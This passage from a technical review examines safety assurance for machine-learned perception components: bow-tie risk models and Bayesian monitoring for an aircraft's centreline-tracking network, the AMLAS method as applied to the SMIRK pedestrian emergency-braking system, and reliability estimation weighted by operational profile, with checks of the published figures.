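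*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives a bow-tie diagram for an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and with no crosswind. The dangerous event in the middle, E3, is that the aircraft strays further from the centreline than allowed. Two of the many possible causes appear on the left. In E1, the controller malfunctions and steers the aircraft away from the centreline. In E2, the centreline markings are invisible or obscured. The harm on the right, E4, is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway.

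Four barriers come before E3: runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy and perception failover. Perception failover disengages the neural network when the aircraft has deviated too far or for too long. The fifth barrier, emergency braking, comes after E3 and should stop the aircraft before it reaches the edge.

The diagram rates the excursion with a number for severity, from 5 (minimal) to 1 (catastrophic), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable). The barriers reduce the rating from 4A, a medium risk, to 4D, a low risk. Severity stays at 4 because, in the group's risk model, barriers change only the probability of harm. The rating therefore does not reflect that emergency braking also makes an excursion slower and less damaging.

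Denney, Pai and Johnson, in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, set out the rules of this model for drone flights. Each barrier has an integrity, the probability that it does not fail dangerously, and a fragility f, which is 1 minus the integrity. A cause leads to the central event only if every barrier in its path fails:

Pr(path) = Pr(cause) × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

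The central event happens if any path succeeds. For two independent paths with probabilities a and b,

Pr(E3) = a + b − ab

where the last term avoids double-counting the runs in which both occur. The harm then requires emergency braking to fail as well:

Pr(E4) = Pr(E3) × f₅

Denney and Pai give E1 and E2 an illustrative probability of 0.05 each. Without barriers, the probability of an excursion under the rules would be 0.0975. With the five barriers, they calculate 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 60,000. The barriers reduce the probability by a factor of about 6,000.

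### When one image misleads several barriers

Multiplying the fragilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently of one another and of the causes, which is doubtful for a system that depends on a camera. Suppose rain hides the centreline and the network mistakes a seam in the concrete for it. If perception failover measures deviation from the network's own estimate, it will register none and leave the network in control. A runtime monitor that examines the same images may find nothing unusual, and emergency braking will not start unless something detects that the aircraft has strayed. The poor image would then have caused both the deviation and the failure of the barriers. A barrier with its own sensor, such as a satellite navigation receiver, would avoid this, so the strength of the objection depends on how engineers build each barrier.

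The effect could be large. Denney and Pai assume that perception failover fails a quarter of the time. If all the other barriers on the obscured-markings path failed whenever it did, the probability of an excursion would be at least 0.05 × 0.25, or one in 80, which is almost 800 times the calculated figure. This is an extreme case, and the probability for a real system would probably lie between the two. But the figures that Denney and Pai publish before and after a change to the obscured-markings path imply that more than nine-tenths of the baseline risk comes through it.

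Denney and colleagues acknowledge in their drone paper that a common cause can link the failures of different barriers. They propose moving the model to a Bayesian network, in which an arrow between two barriers would show that if one fails, the other is more likely to fail. In 2023 the group's slides still listed dependencies between barriers as an extension to the safety model.

AdvoCATE has some automatic checks on bow-ties that help a little. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* (Denney, Pai and Whiteside) describes a warning that appears when the same control (a specific measure within a barrier) occurs twice on a path, such as once before the central event and once after it. Another warning marks a pair of events with no barrier between them. These checks compare entries in the diagram, so two controls with different names that both depend on the wing camera would pass.

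### Estimating the true offset during a taxi run

The bow-tie describes taxiing in general. During a particular run, the system also needs to know whether the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline at that moment. The neural network's estimate cannot settle this alone, because the network may be wrong. Asaadi and colleagues therefore calculate what they call an assurance measure:

Pr(|true cross-track error| < 2 m)

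They calculate it with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same set of linked variables at each time step. The variables are:

- the true cross-track error, which the model has to infer, divided into nine intervals, of which seven lie within 2 metres of the centreline and two stretch from there to the runway's edges;
- the neural network's estimate of the cross-track error, divided into six intervals;
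- its estimate of the heading error, divided into three intervals with boundaries at 3 degrees to either side;
- a yes-or-no outlier flag, which shows whether a monitor has found the image to be unlike the training data;
- the image itself, as a list of pixel values.

The true position at each step depends on the true position one step earlier, because an aircraft cannot jump sideways. It also depends on the neural network's earlier estimates, because the controller used them to steer. The current image and the outlier flag provide the remaining information. Asaadi and colleagues added the flag after finding in earlier work that outlier images could mislead the neural network.

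The probabilities that link one time step to the next came from simulation data. To estimate the aircraft's probable position from an image, the group first considered a Gaussian process, a statistical method that modelled the neural network's error on each image, but this took too much computation. They instead trained 280 decision trees, each of which sorts an image through a series of simple tests on its contents. Together, the trees give a probability for each of the nine intervals. The assurance measure therefore interprets the image separately from the neural network, although both use the same camera.

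The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner intervals. The model can also forecast the aircraft's position two seconds ahead without new images, in six steps of a third of a second each. The group chose two seconds based on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

All the data came from a commercial flight simulator, in which the aircraft taxied at constant speed along runways with centrelines of varying quality. The weather was clear or overcast, and the time of day ranged from 7:30 am to 2 pm. The group did not have the neural network's training images, so it used about 37,000 others from the same conditions for the Bayesian model. The data did not include dusk, so the experiments provide little evidence about the scenario in the bow-tie diagram.

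### How well the estimate worked

Asaadi and colleagues show only one taxi scenario in detail. In that scenario, the assurance measure was about 95 per cent, and the aircraft's true position was in the interval to which the model assigned the highest probability.

The group considered the measure too low, and rejected the 2-metre claim, if the probability of being 2 metres or more from the centreline reached 30 per cent. This figure came from the engineering judgement of their industrial partners, who wanted to prevent excursions without stopping the aircraft too often. Software on the aircraft used the measure to choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping.

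The group tested the measure by comparing it with the neural network's own estimate in conditions that were not used to develop either. In the table, sensitivity is the share of moments within the 2-metre limit that the method correctly recognised. Specificity is the share of moments outside the limit that it correctly recognised, and low specificity is more dangerous than low sensitivity.

| Neural network's training conditions | Test conditions | Network's sensitivity | Network's specificity | Measure's sensitivity | Measure's specificity |
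|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

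Under an overcast sky, the network trained only in clear weather recognised 1 per cent of the moments when the aircraft was outside the limit. The assurance measure recognised 99 per cent of them, but it also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the moments when the aircraft was within the limit. The network also did badly in clear weather at 11:45 am, although its training had covered clear mornings. In those conditions, the assurance measure missed a fifth of the violations.

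These results are good evidence that the measure can catch errors that the neural network does not reveal, but weaker evidence that its probabilities are accurate. A method can separate good positions from bad ones at a 30 per cent threshold even if its 95 per cent predictions are right only 85 per cent of the time. The comparison also somewhat favours the measure, because the network gives only a single distance. If it estimates 1.9 metres when the truth is 2.1, that counts as a missed violation, while the measure flags a violation once the probability of one reaches 30 per cent. The perfect scores are hard to interpret because the results table gives no sample sizes. Asaadi and colleagues say they are cautiously optimistic and that the validation is not exhaustive.

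A bigger problem arises when the observations are unlike anything in the model's data. Asaadi and colleagues chose a model that then gives a uniform distribution over the true position, which they consider an advantage because it reflects the uncertainty. But seven of the nine intervals lie within 2 metres of the centreline. If all nine are equally probable, the assurance measure is 7/9, or 78 per cent, and the probability of a violation is 22 per cent. This is below the 30 per cent threshold, so the claim would pass even though the model had no useful information about the aircraft's position.

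Someone reading only the assurance measure would miss the problem, but a separate response to the outlier flag could still stop the aircraft. The group's 2023 slides show anomaly detection next to the forecast, with examples including shadows, an obscured centreline and a runway intersection where the centreline disappears.

### Indicators and practical drift

An operator cannot tell from an estimate of risk two seconds ahead whether taxiing has become riskier over the past year. Denney and Pai are particularly concerned about practical drift, the gradual loss of safety margins as people adjust a system to improve performance. For example, an airport might want aircraft to clear the runway sooner, and so keep the neural network engaged for longer before perception failover disconnects it. If no accident follows, the change seems harmless, and the operator may relax another barrier. The aircraft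 then operates at a higher risk than the regulator approved, although nobody intended this.

Denney and Pai use the term dynamic assurance for continued, justified confidence that the risk in operation still matches the approved baseline. Their method depends on safety indicators, each of which is a measured quantity with a threshold and an exposure. For the taxiing aircraft, the overall target is a 10⁻⁶ probability of an excursion per taxi operation, so the indicator is at most one excursion in a million operations.

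A threshold of one excursion in a million operations does not reliably show whether a system meets the target. By ordinary probability, a system that met the target exactly would have two or more excursions, and so fail, about a quarter of the time. A system with twice that excursion rate would pass about 40 per cent of the time.

Denney and Pai then derive an indicator for the conditions in the bow-tie, a wet runway at dusk with low visibility. If 10 per cent of all taxi operations take place in these conditions, the exposure falls from a million operations to 100,000, and the indicator becomes at most one excursion in 10⁵ such operations.

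This makes the target ten times less strict for the difficult conditions. A rate of 10⁻⁵ in a tenth of operations contributes 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ to the overall rate, which is the full target, so the other 900,000 of every million operations would have to produce no excursions. If engineers divided taxiing into ten equally common sets of conditions and gave each the same indicator, all ten could be exactly on target while the overall rate was 10⁻⁵, ten times too high.

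A different allocation would avoid this, such as keeping 10⁻⁶ for every set of conditions, or giving the difficult conditions half the total allowance and dividing the rest among the others. The target rates, each multiplied by the share of operations it covers, must add up to no more than 10⁻⁶. Denney and Pai leave the combined risk across all operating conditions to future work.

### Updating the risk from ten taxi operations

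Excursions are too rare to reveal drift quickly, so Denney and Pai use counts of barrier failures, which are more common, to revise the calculated probability of an excursion. Their example uses invented numbers.

Before deployment, perception failover works in 24 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai represent this with a beta distribution, Beta(24, 8), which describes the plausibility of each possible value of the barrier's integrity. Its mean is 24/32, or 0.75. New results add to the counts of successes and failures.

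They also set an indicator for this barrier of at most two failures in ten operations. A barrier that still worked 75 per cent of the time would exceed this limit in about 47 per cent of samples of ten operations, so an operator should expect frequent false alarms.

After deployment, the operator delays disengaging the neural network to free the runway sooner. In the next ten operations, perception failover violates its requirement four times. Denney and Pai insist on counting violations against the original requirement, even though the operator has loosened the rule in practice, because relaxing a barrier would otherwise hide its failures.

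The updated distribution is Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714. Denney and Pai infer that the markings must also have been obscured on four occasions, because otherwise the barrier would not have been needed. This raises the probability of obscured markings from 0.05 to 0.067. The operator then allows a larger offset from the centreline, which delays emergency braking and lowers its integrity to 0.96. The earlier integrity of emergency braking in the table below follows from the published probabilities.

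| Stage | Perception failover works | Markings obscured | Emergency braking works | Probability of an excursion | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 0.75 | 0.05 | about 0.996 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4D, low |
| Network disengaged later | 0.714 | 0.067 | about 0.996 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4D, low |
| Braking also delayed | 0.714 | 0.067 | 0.96 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4C, medium |

The most useful result is the risk ratio, which is the current probability divided by the approved one. After the first change the ratio is 1.49 but the category is still 4D, so an operator who checked only the category would miss the 49% increase. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the ratio over time, because a steady rise would reveal drift before the category changed.

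Denney and Pai report a ratio of about 10 for the second change, but their definition requires comparison with the approved baseline, which gives 15. They divided by the probability after the first change, which had already risen above the baseline. Repeating this mistake at each step would hide the gradual increase that the ratio should expose.

The baseline also misses its target, since the indicator for these conditions allows one excursion in 10⁵ operations and the calculated baseline is 1.6 in 10⁵. Denney and Pai assume that the baseline meets the target and report a violation only after the second change. Denney and colleagues recommended in their 2023 slides that an operator cease operation if a revised risk exceeds the target, and by that standard the aircraft in the example should not have entered service.

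The example also counts the ten operations inconsistently. It treats them as ten demands on perception failover, with six successes, but for the probability of obscured markings it counts only four of them as cases that called on the barrier. If there were four demands, the barrier failed every time, so its mean integrity should fall to 24/36, or 0.667, and the risk of an excursion would increase by roughly 70 per cent instead of 49 per cent. If there were ten, the markings were obscured ten times, so the probability of obscured markings should rise to 20/210, or 0.095, and the risk would increase by roughly 110 per cent.

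Four obscured runs in ten should alarm an engineer who had expected one in 20. If the original estimate were right, the chance of seeing four or more would be about one in a thousand. The update barely changes the estimate because the original has the weight of 200 observations. Someone looking at the raw counts might well conclude that the runway had changed or that the original estimate was wrong.

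These problems show that the figures can be inconsistent with one another even when each formula is valid on its own. The numbers are only illustrative, so the problems do not mean the method is unsound.

### Matching the indicators to the argument

Denney and Pai want to keep the indicators and the argument consistent. They start from a basic argument that follows the bow-tie diagram from right to left. The claim that an excursion is acceptably unlikely rests on the claim that its causes are under control, which rests on claims that the barriers work and that each cause has its stated probability. Every indicator should correspond to one of these claims.

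Their formal condition uses two operations. F takes an argument and extracts its indicators. G takes a set of indicators and builds a basic argument around them. The condition is

F;G ≤ I and G;F = I

where F;G means applying F and then G, and I means leaving the input unchanged. The first part allows the original argument to contain more reasoning than the one rebuilt from its indicators, but it must contain at least that much. The second part says that building an argument from a set of indicators and then extracting them again must return the same set.

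A tool that enforced this condition could find an indicator with no supporting rationale, or a measurable claim about perception failover that nobody monitored. It would not find a badly chosen threshold. For example, the indicator of one excursion in 10⁵ operations would be unchanged after the round trip, even if the overall target required a stricter threshold. Denney and Pai also exclude changes to the barriers, such as replacing one with another.

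AdvoCATE implements part of this scheme. Denney and Pai describe a preliminary version that imports data from simulations or external sensors as they arrive, calculates the indicators over many runs, and links them to events, barriers, goals and assumptions. A table shows indicators in green if they meet their thresholds and in red otherwise. Denney and Pai do not list a test of the formal condition among the tool's functions. The tool uses only the mean of each distribution, so it treats a barrier with 24 successes in 32 tests the same as one with 24,000 in 32,000.

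The 2023 slides describe a related feature that colours the argument itself. An engineer attaches a condition to a piece of evidence, such as that a signal has arrived for the last three time steps, and the resulting colour spreads upwards through the goals. A goal is green only if all the goals beneath it are green. The slides give two rules for red. Under the strict rule, one red goal makes its parent red. Under the permissive rule, a parent becomes red only if none of its other goals is green. The slides don't specify a colour under the permissive rule for a parent with one red goal and one green goal, which is a common situation because one barrier can fail while the others work.

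### From a safety target to the network's error rate

The calculations for the taxiing aircraft assign an integrity to perception failover as a whole. They include neither the neural network's error rate nor a requirement for its accuracy. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses this gap for a different system, a neural network that detects No Entry signs on an airport's surface so that the aircraft can warn its crew.

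The derivation starts from aviation guidance, which allows a failure with minor effects at most once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment of the system had allocated a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missing a sign because of the network. Assuming two signs per flight, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The network has 12 images in which to detect each sign, and the software confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. Pai's method converts the per-sign probability into that confirmation threshold and a maximum probability of missing the sign in a single image. This maximum relates directly to the network's performance on new images, which a test team can measure.

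Successive images of one sign look much alike, so a network that misses the sign in one image may well miss it in the next. The step from single images to whole signs therefore depends on how errors cluster, which is the same independence problem as before. Even so, the result is a requirement for the learned component that an argument can trace back to a safety target, which the taxiing example lacks.

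### Which checks reach the network

AdvoCATE runs the same structural checks on the taxiing argument as on any other, along with some for the bow-tie, such as the warning about repeated controls. None of these checks depends on what the neural network does.

For the learned component, the tool mainly contributes a consistency check. If perception failover fails more often than its indicator allows, the table turns red and the links lead to the claims that need attention. A static safety case would not flag this. But the check covers only whether measurements agree with thresholds. In the published example, only a manual comparison revealed that the baseline exceeded its own target.

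AdvoCATE also automates some inference by calculating the probability of an excursion from the lower-level probabilities in the model. The calculation follows from the model's rules, but the tool does not test whether the barriers are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail when they share a camera.

People still do almost all of the evidence checking. The assurance measure runs on the aircraft, outside AdvoCATE, and evaluates the network's output from moment to moment using probabilities learned in a simulator. A person has to decide whether images from simulated mornings and early afternoons can support a claim about a wet runway at dusk.

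## AMLAS and an emergency-braking system

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for deciding what a safety argument for a neural network should claim about its training data, its tests and its place in the wider system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a GSN pattern to fill in. The stages use or produce 34 artefacts, such as documents, data sets and test results. The method is intended mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before going into service.

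### Six stages and their patterns

| Stage | Main claim in the pattern | What the team must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the stated environment | Descriptions of the system, the component and the environment, and the allocated requirements |
| Requirements | Measurable requirements on the model are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and the model meets them | Results of expert reviews or simulations that test the translation |
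| Data | The data for development, internal testing and verification are sufficient | A justification of the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and validation results |
| Learning | The team developed the model well enough | Internal test results and a log of decisions about the model and its training |
| Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that the developers did not use | Test results, formal proofs or both, and a log showing that the verifiers were independent |
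| Deployment | The component meets its requirements inside the system and continues to do so in operation | Integration tests, a log of erroneous behaviour, and evidence of monitoring and safe responses |

The scoping pattern assumes that the system's designers gave the component the right safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues leave this assumption to be justified in the whole system's safety case, so AMLAS cannot make up for a poor hazard analysis.

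In the requirements stage, the team turns a statement about the world into something it can measure. In the guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing. One resulting performance requirement is to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and a robustness requirement is to detect people whatever their pose. No calculation leads from "identify pedestrians" to 0.93, so the pattern includes a justification node in which the team explains the translation.

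Data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant data match the intended use, so aerial photographs would not suit a system that uses a car's camera. Complete data cover the range of operating conditions, accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data contain enough examples of each important group. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting kidney failure for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men.

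Software can check some of this. In one of the guidance's examples, a network has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a program can list those that have no images. A person has to decide whether these are the right conditions to vary and whether a missing combination matters.

The guidance does not show how to support some of the claims in the verification and deployment patterns. One is that the test platform sufficiently represents the platform the component will run on. If the team uses formal proofs, it must also claim that the mathematical model in the proof behaves like the trained network. For the claim that the component continues to behave safely in operation, the guidance refers readers to other York material.

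### The design of SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents what the team believes is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its creators. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator. The team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 network, a widely used object detector, to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If the network finds one, an anomaly filter checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a simple rule engine looks for physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian. If the image passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

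The filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large error suggests that the image is unlike those in the training data. Rejecting such images should prevent SMIRK from braking for an object that the detector has mistaken for a person. If the filter rejects an object once, SMIRK ignores that object in all later images.

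Borg and colleagues deliberately chose easy conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

### From a missed pedestrian to a test result

The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian would probably be more severe, but the driver could still brake. Ghost braking could also be fatal, and the driver could not counteract it.

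The argument about missed pedestrians starts from the system requirement that SMIRK brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The learned component must therefore identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. The measurable version of this requirement allows it to miss pedestrians in at most 7 per cent of images taken within 50 metres of them.

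The numbers are the weakest step in this chain. The target of 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres comes from an example that Hawkins and colleagues included in the AMLAS guidance only as an illustration. The 7 per cent limit follows earlier research. Borg and colleagues say they confirmed the accuracy target in a feasibility analysis and system tests, but they derive neither number from an acceptable rate of collisions. Pai's method for No Entry signs did start from such a rate.

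The 7 per cent limit leads to a data requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the operating environment. The team took these types from the simulator's catalogue, which had eight usable figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances.

To show that the data were balanced, Borg and colleagues compared the eight human figures with Swedish statistics on pedestrian deaths. Children make up 12.5 per cent of the SMIRK data and 12 per cent of the deaths. But AMLAS requires each of the three data sets to meet the data requirements, and the team divided the figures among them. The development data contain only two men and a woman, all in casual or business clothes. The boy and the construction worker appear only in the verification data.

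This division makes the verification test harder, because the network has to recognise people it has never seen. It also means the development data alone do not meet the requirement to cover every type of pedestrian.

Engineers from a different company carried out the verification. Within 50 metres, the network alone missed a pedestrian in 0.18 per cent of images. With the anomaly filter, the miss rate rose to 3.2 per cent, still below the limit of 7 per cent.

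The average hides a high miss rate for the construction worker. The filter discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and the results by pedestrian type show that 2,546 of these were detections of the construction worker. The three pedestrian figures in the verification data performed the same scenarios, so he appears in roughly 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. SMIRK therefore missed him in almost 9 per cent of those images, which is above the limit.

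The likely reason is that the construction worker's clothes look unlike anything in the development data. Borg and colleagues called children the most troublesome group, examined the results for them separately, and found that those results met the requirements. Their log of erroneous behaviour covers distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the filter's poor performance at close range, but not the construction worker. SMIRK did brake for him in all four planned driving scenarios that include him.

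### Two requirements in conflict

The table gives the main results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

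Neither version of the component meets all the written requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that the version with the filter does. The network alone makes too many false detections. The filter solves this by rejecting more images, but this causes too many repeated misses.

The discrepancy comes from a change in the last limit. The requirement is that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the component does not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. This allows 1 per cent of sequences to fail, but the results tables use a limit of 3 per cent. If 3 per cent was the intended limit, the component passes and the requirement contains an error. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference.

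The camera takes ten images a second, so SMIRK can usually recover from missing a pedestrian in one image, but missing the pedestrian in several consecutive images delays braking.

SMIRK met two other requirements. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100.

The false detection rate is hard to interpret. Borg and colleagues count a detection as false if the area shared by the network's box and the correct box is less than half the area they cover together. A child detected with a badly fitting box therefore counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right. About half of the network's 330 false detections were of children, and the rest were of pyramids.

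The rate of false detections also depends on the mix of images. Only about 3 per cent of the verification images contain no pedestrian, and only some of these show a cube or a pyramid. If the team had included twice as many pyramids, the rate for the network alone would probably have been much higher, even though the network would have been no worse at telling a pyramid from a person.

### Driving tests in the simulator

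The team next tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, then repeated the scenarios with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision but counted as passes, because the test required SMIRK to start braking, not to avoid the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. The short distance does not fully explain this, because braking as hard as in the first collision would have slowed the car by about 4 metres per second in the time available.

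The 25 scenarios do not cover every pair of planned test values, although Borg and colleagues say they do. Six types of pedestrian and five directions of movement make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. Some pairs might be impossible to turn into a collision, but a car could hit a child walking straight towards it, and the running woman is the only pedestrian in the scenarios who comes straight towards the car.

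The scenarios with shapes have a similar gap. The plan includes stationary objects and objects that start in the middle of the road, but all 13 shapes move in from the side, so the tests do not show whether SMIRK would brake for a traffic cone standing in its lane. In about half of the pedestrian scenarios, the car's reported starting speed is also outside the planned range.

A program could have found all of these gaps by comparing the list of scenarios with the test plan, a consistency check that requires no understanding of driving.

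### What the project cost and left open

SMIRK took a two-year project involving a research institute, a university and several companies. Borg and colleagues do not report the working hours, but they conclude that even a component for such limited conditions needs a large safety case. The team held formal inspections of the system and data requirements, in which reviewers read the documents separately and then met to compare the problems they had found. It also had to train its members to interpret the detection scores.

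Liability concerns also made the companies reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were responsible for SMIRK's safety, so the team removed much of the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. It would be a serious loss in a real safety case, because an assessor needs to know who did the checking.

"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" leaves the move to a real car to future research. It predicts that the requirements will carry over but that the data and deployment stages will change the most. In the simulator, nothing appears on the road unless the team puts it there, so the network was given few examples of objects other than pedestrians. All the pedestrians also had the same radar signature. SMIRK operates only in the simulator, so the claim that the test platform represents the operational one needs little support, but for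 a real car it would be one of the hardest claims to support.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

SMIRK's scores are averages over the images the team chose to generate. At roadworks, where most pedestrians might be construction workers, the same component would miss more people. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by weighting errors according to the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

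They estimate λ, the probability that a classifier gets its next random input wrong, in four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells. Each cell must be small enough that all the inputs in it should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in cell i, by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. Estimate λᵢ, the probability of an error within cell i, by running the classifier on random inputs from that cell.
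4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add the results: λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

For example, if a classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs in a region that accounts for 2 per cent of its operation, that region adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to λ.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, each with one of two labels. The closest points with different labels are about 0.004 apart, so they divide the square into a grid of 250 by 250 cells. They estimate λ at 0.49 per cent, but the classifier was wrong on 1.8 per cent of ordinary test points.

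Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the classifier is robust, meaning small changes to an input rarely change its output. But they also assume that the data follow the operational profile. If the test points also follow it, the test error is itself an estimate of λ, so the two numbers should be close.

Part of the gap may come from how they label empty cells, which contain no collected data. They give each empty cell the classifier's most common prediction at random points within it. If the classifier is consistently wrong there, its wrong answer is treated as correct and its estimated error rate is near zero. Their other examples fit this explanation. The test error was almost ten times the estimate (8 per cent against 0.83 per cent) with sparse data, which leaves more cells empty, but only about one and a half times the estimate with dense data.

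The published confidence bound of 0.49 per cent may also be wrong. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. The results table lists a variance of 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the bound should be about 0.88 per cent. Adding 1.96 times the variance instead gives the published figure. Either the variance column is mislabelled and contains standard deviations, or the published bound is much too low.

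Images make the calculation harder because a small colour image can contain almost 200,000 numbers, far too many for a grid. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a short list of features, eight for a simulated underwater vehicle, and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test the classifier on small variations of a random sample of images. The uncertainty they report comes only from the choice of sample and leaves out any error in the operational profile. That error could be large because developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of object, regardless of how often each appears in use.

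For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues also connect λ to the safety of the whole system. They use a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine to cause an accident. In one branch, a misclassified object leads the vehicle too close to an underwater structure. Working down the tree from a tolerable accident rate would give a limit on λ, whereas SMIRK's 7 per cent has no such derivation. They propose basing the tolerable rate on statistics for human divers and remote operators but found that these might not exist, so the rate has yet to be set.

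Their method can reveal when an apparent improvement reduces reliability. They trained a sign detector for a small ground vehicle on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, but its average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that such training can make a component less reliable if it lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

### What a tool can fill in

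AAIP (2022), the York programme behind AMLAS, launched a free tool that it said would "automatically create the safety case" for a learned component. The tool is an add-in for the diagram program Microsoft Visio and follows version 1.1 of the AMLAS guidance. In August 2026 York was still offering the first release, from May 2022, and described it as a prototype on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page.

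According to the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022), the tool copies a reference to each artefact into every argument that uses it. If the user enters two performance requirements and three robustness requirements, the tool creates a verification branch for each. Users have to write all the justifications and assumptions and some of the goals themselves.

Automatic references would prevent some clerical errors. AMLAS labels its artefacts with letters, and SMIRK's written safety case labels the learning argument with the data argument's letter. The verification argument in the same safety case cites the pattern for the learning stage instead of the one for verification. The AMLAS guidance contains a similar mistake, listing the verification pattern as the input for the deployment argument.

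The progress display is less useful because the tool marks an artefact as complete once the user attaches a file or changes the placeholder text. It does not check the contents, so a team could reach 100 per cent with empty files.

The tool would also miss SMIRK's more serious problems, because it stores references to files and not the numbers inside them. If the requirements, data sets and results were structured records like those in AdvoCATE, software could compare the 1 per cent limit with the 3 per cent in the results tables. It could also apply the 7 per cent limit to each type of pedestrian and find the failure for the construction worker, if someone had decided that the limit should hold for each type and not only on average.

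Researchers continue to use and extend AMLAS. York's list of AMLAS applications includes a satellite system for detecting wildfires and a decision aid for treating sepsis. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to components that learn by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which concerns driving models that combine vision and language, includes AMLAS among recent assurance methods.

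*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and for relying on manual work, with little tool support for managing evidence or generating safety cases. The first criticism is only partly fair, because the deployment stage requires monitoring in operation. However, the guidance gives little detail on how to use the monitoring results in the safety argument. The second criticism is hard to dispute, since the Visio tool does little with evidence except link to it.

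*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) goes further towards automation. It bases a safety argument for a parking system's object detector on AMLAS patterns, then translates the argument into a formal structure so that software can calculate confidence values from evidence about the model and its operation.

Such calculations still depend on someone choosing suitable evidence. A program could confirm that SMIRK's data include all eight figures in the catalogue, but it could not determine whether those figures represent the people on a rural road, because the team used the catalogue to define who those people were.

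## Arguments rebuilt when the design or evidence changes

SMIRK's requirements and test results were in separate documents, so nothing flagged that they gave different limits. Several research tools prevent such mismatches by connecting the argument to the engineering models and test results. When an engineer changes a model or a proof fails, the tool rebuilds the argument or marks the claims that no longer hold. This is a strong consistency check, but it relies on the models describing the real system correctly and on reasoning written for the old design still suiting the new one.

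### Resolute and a drone's command link

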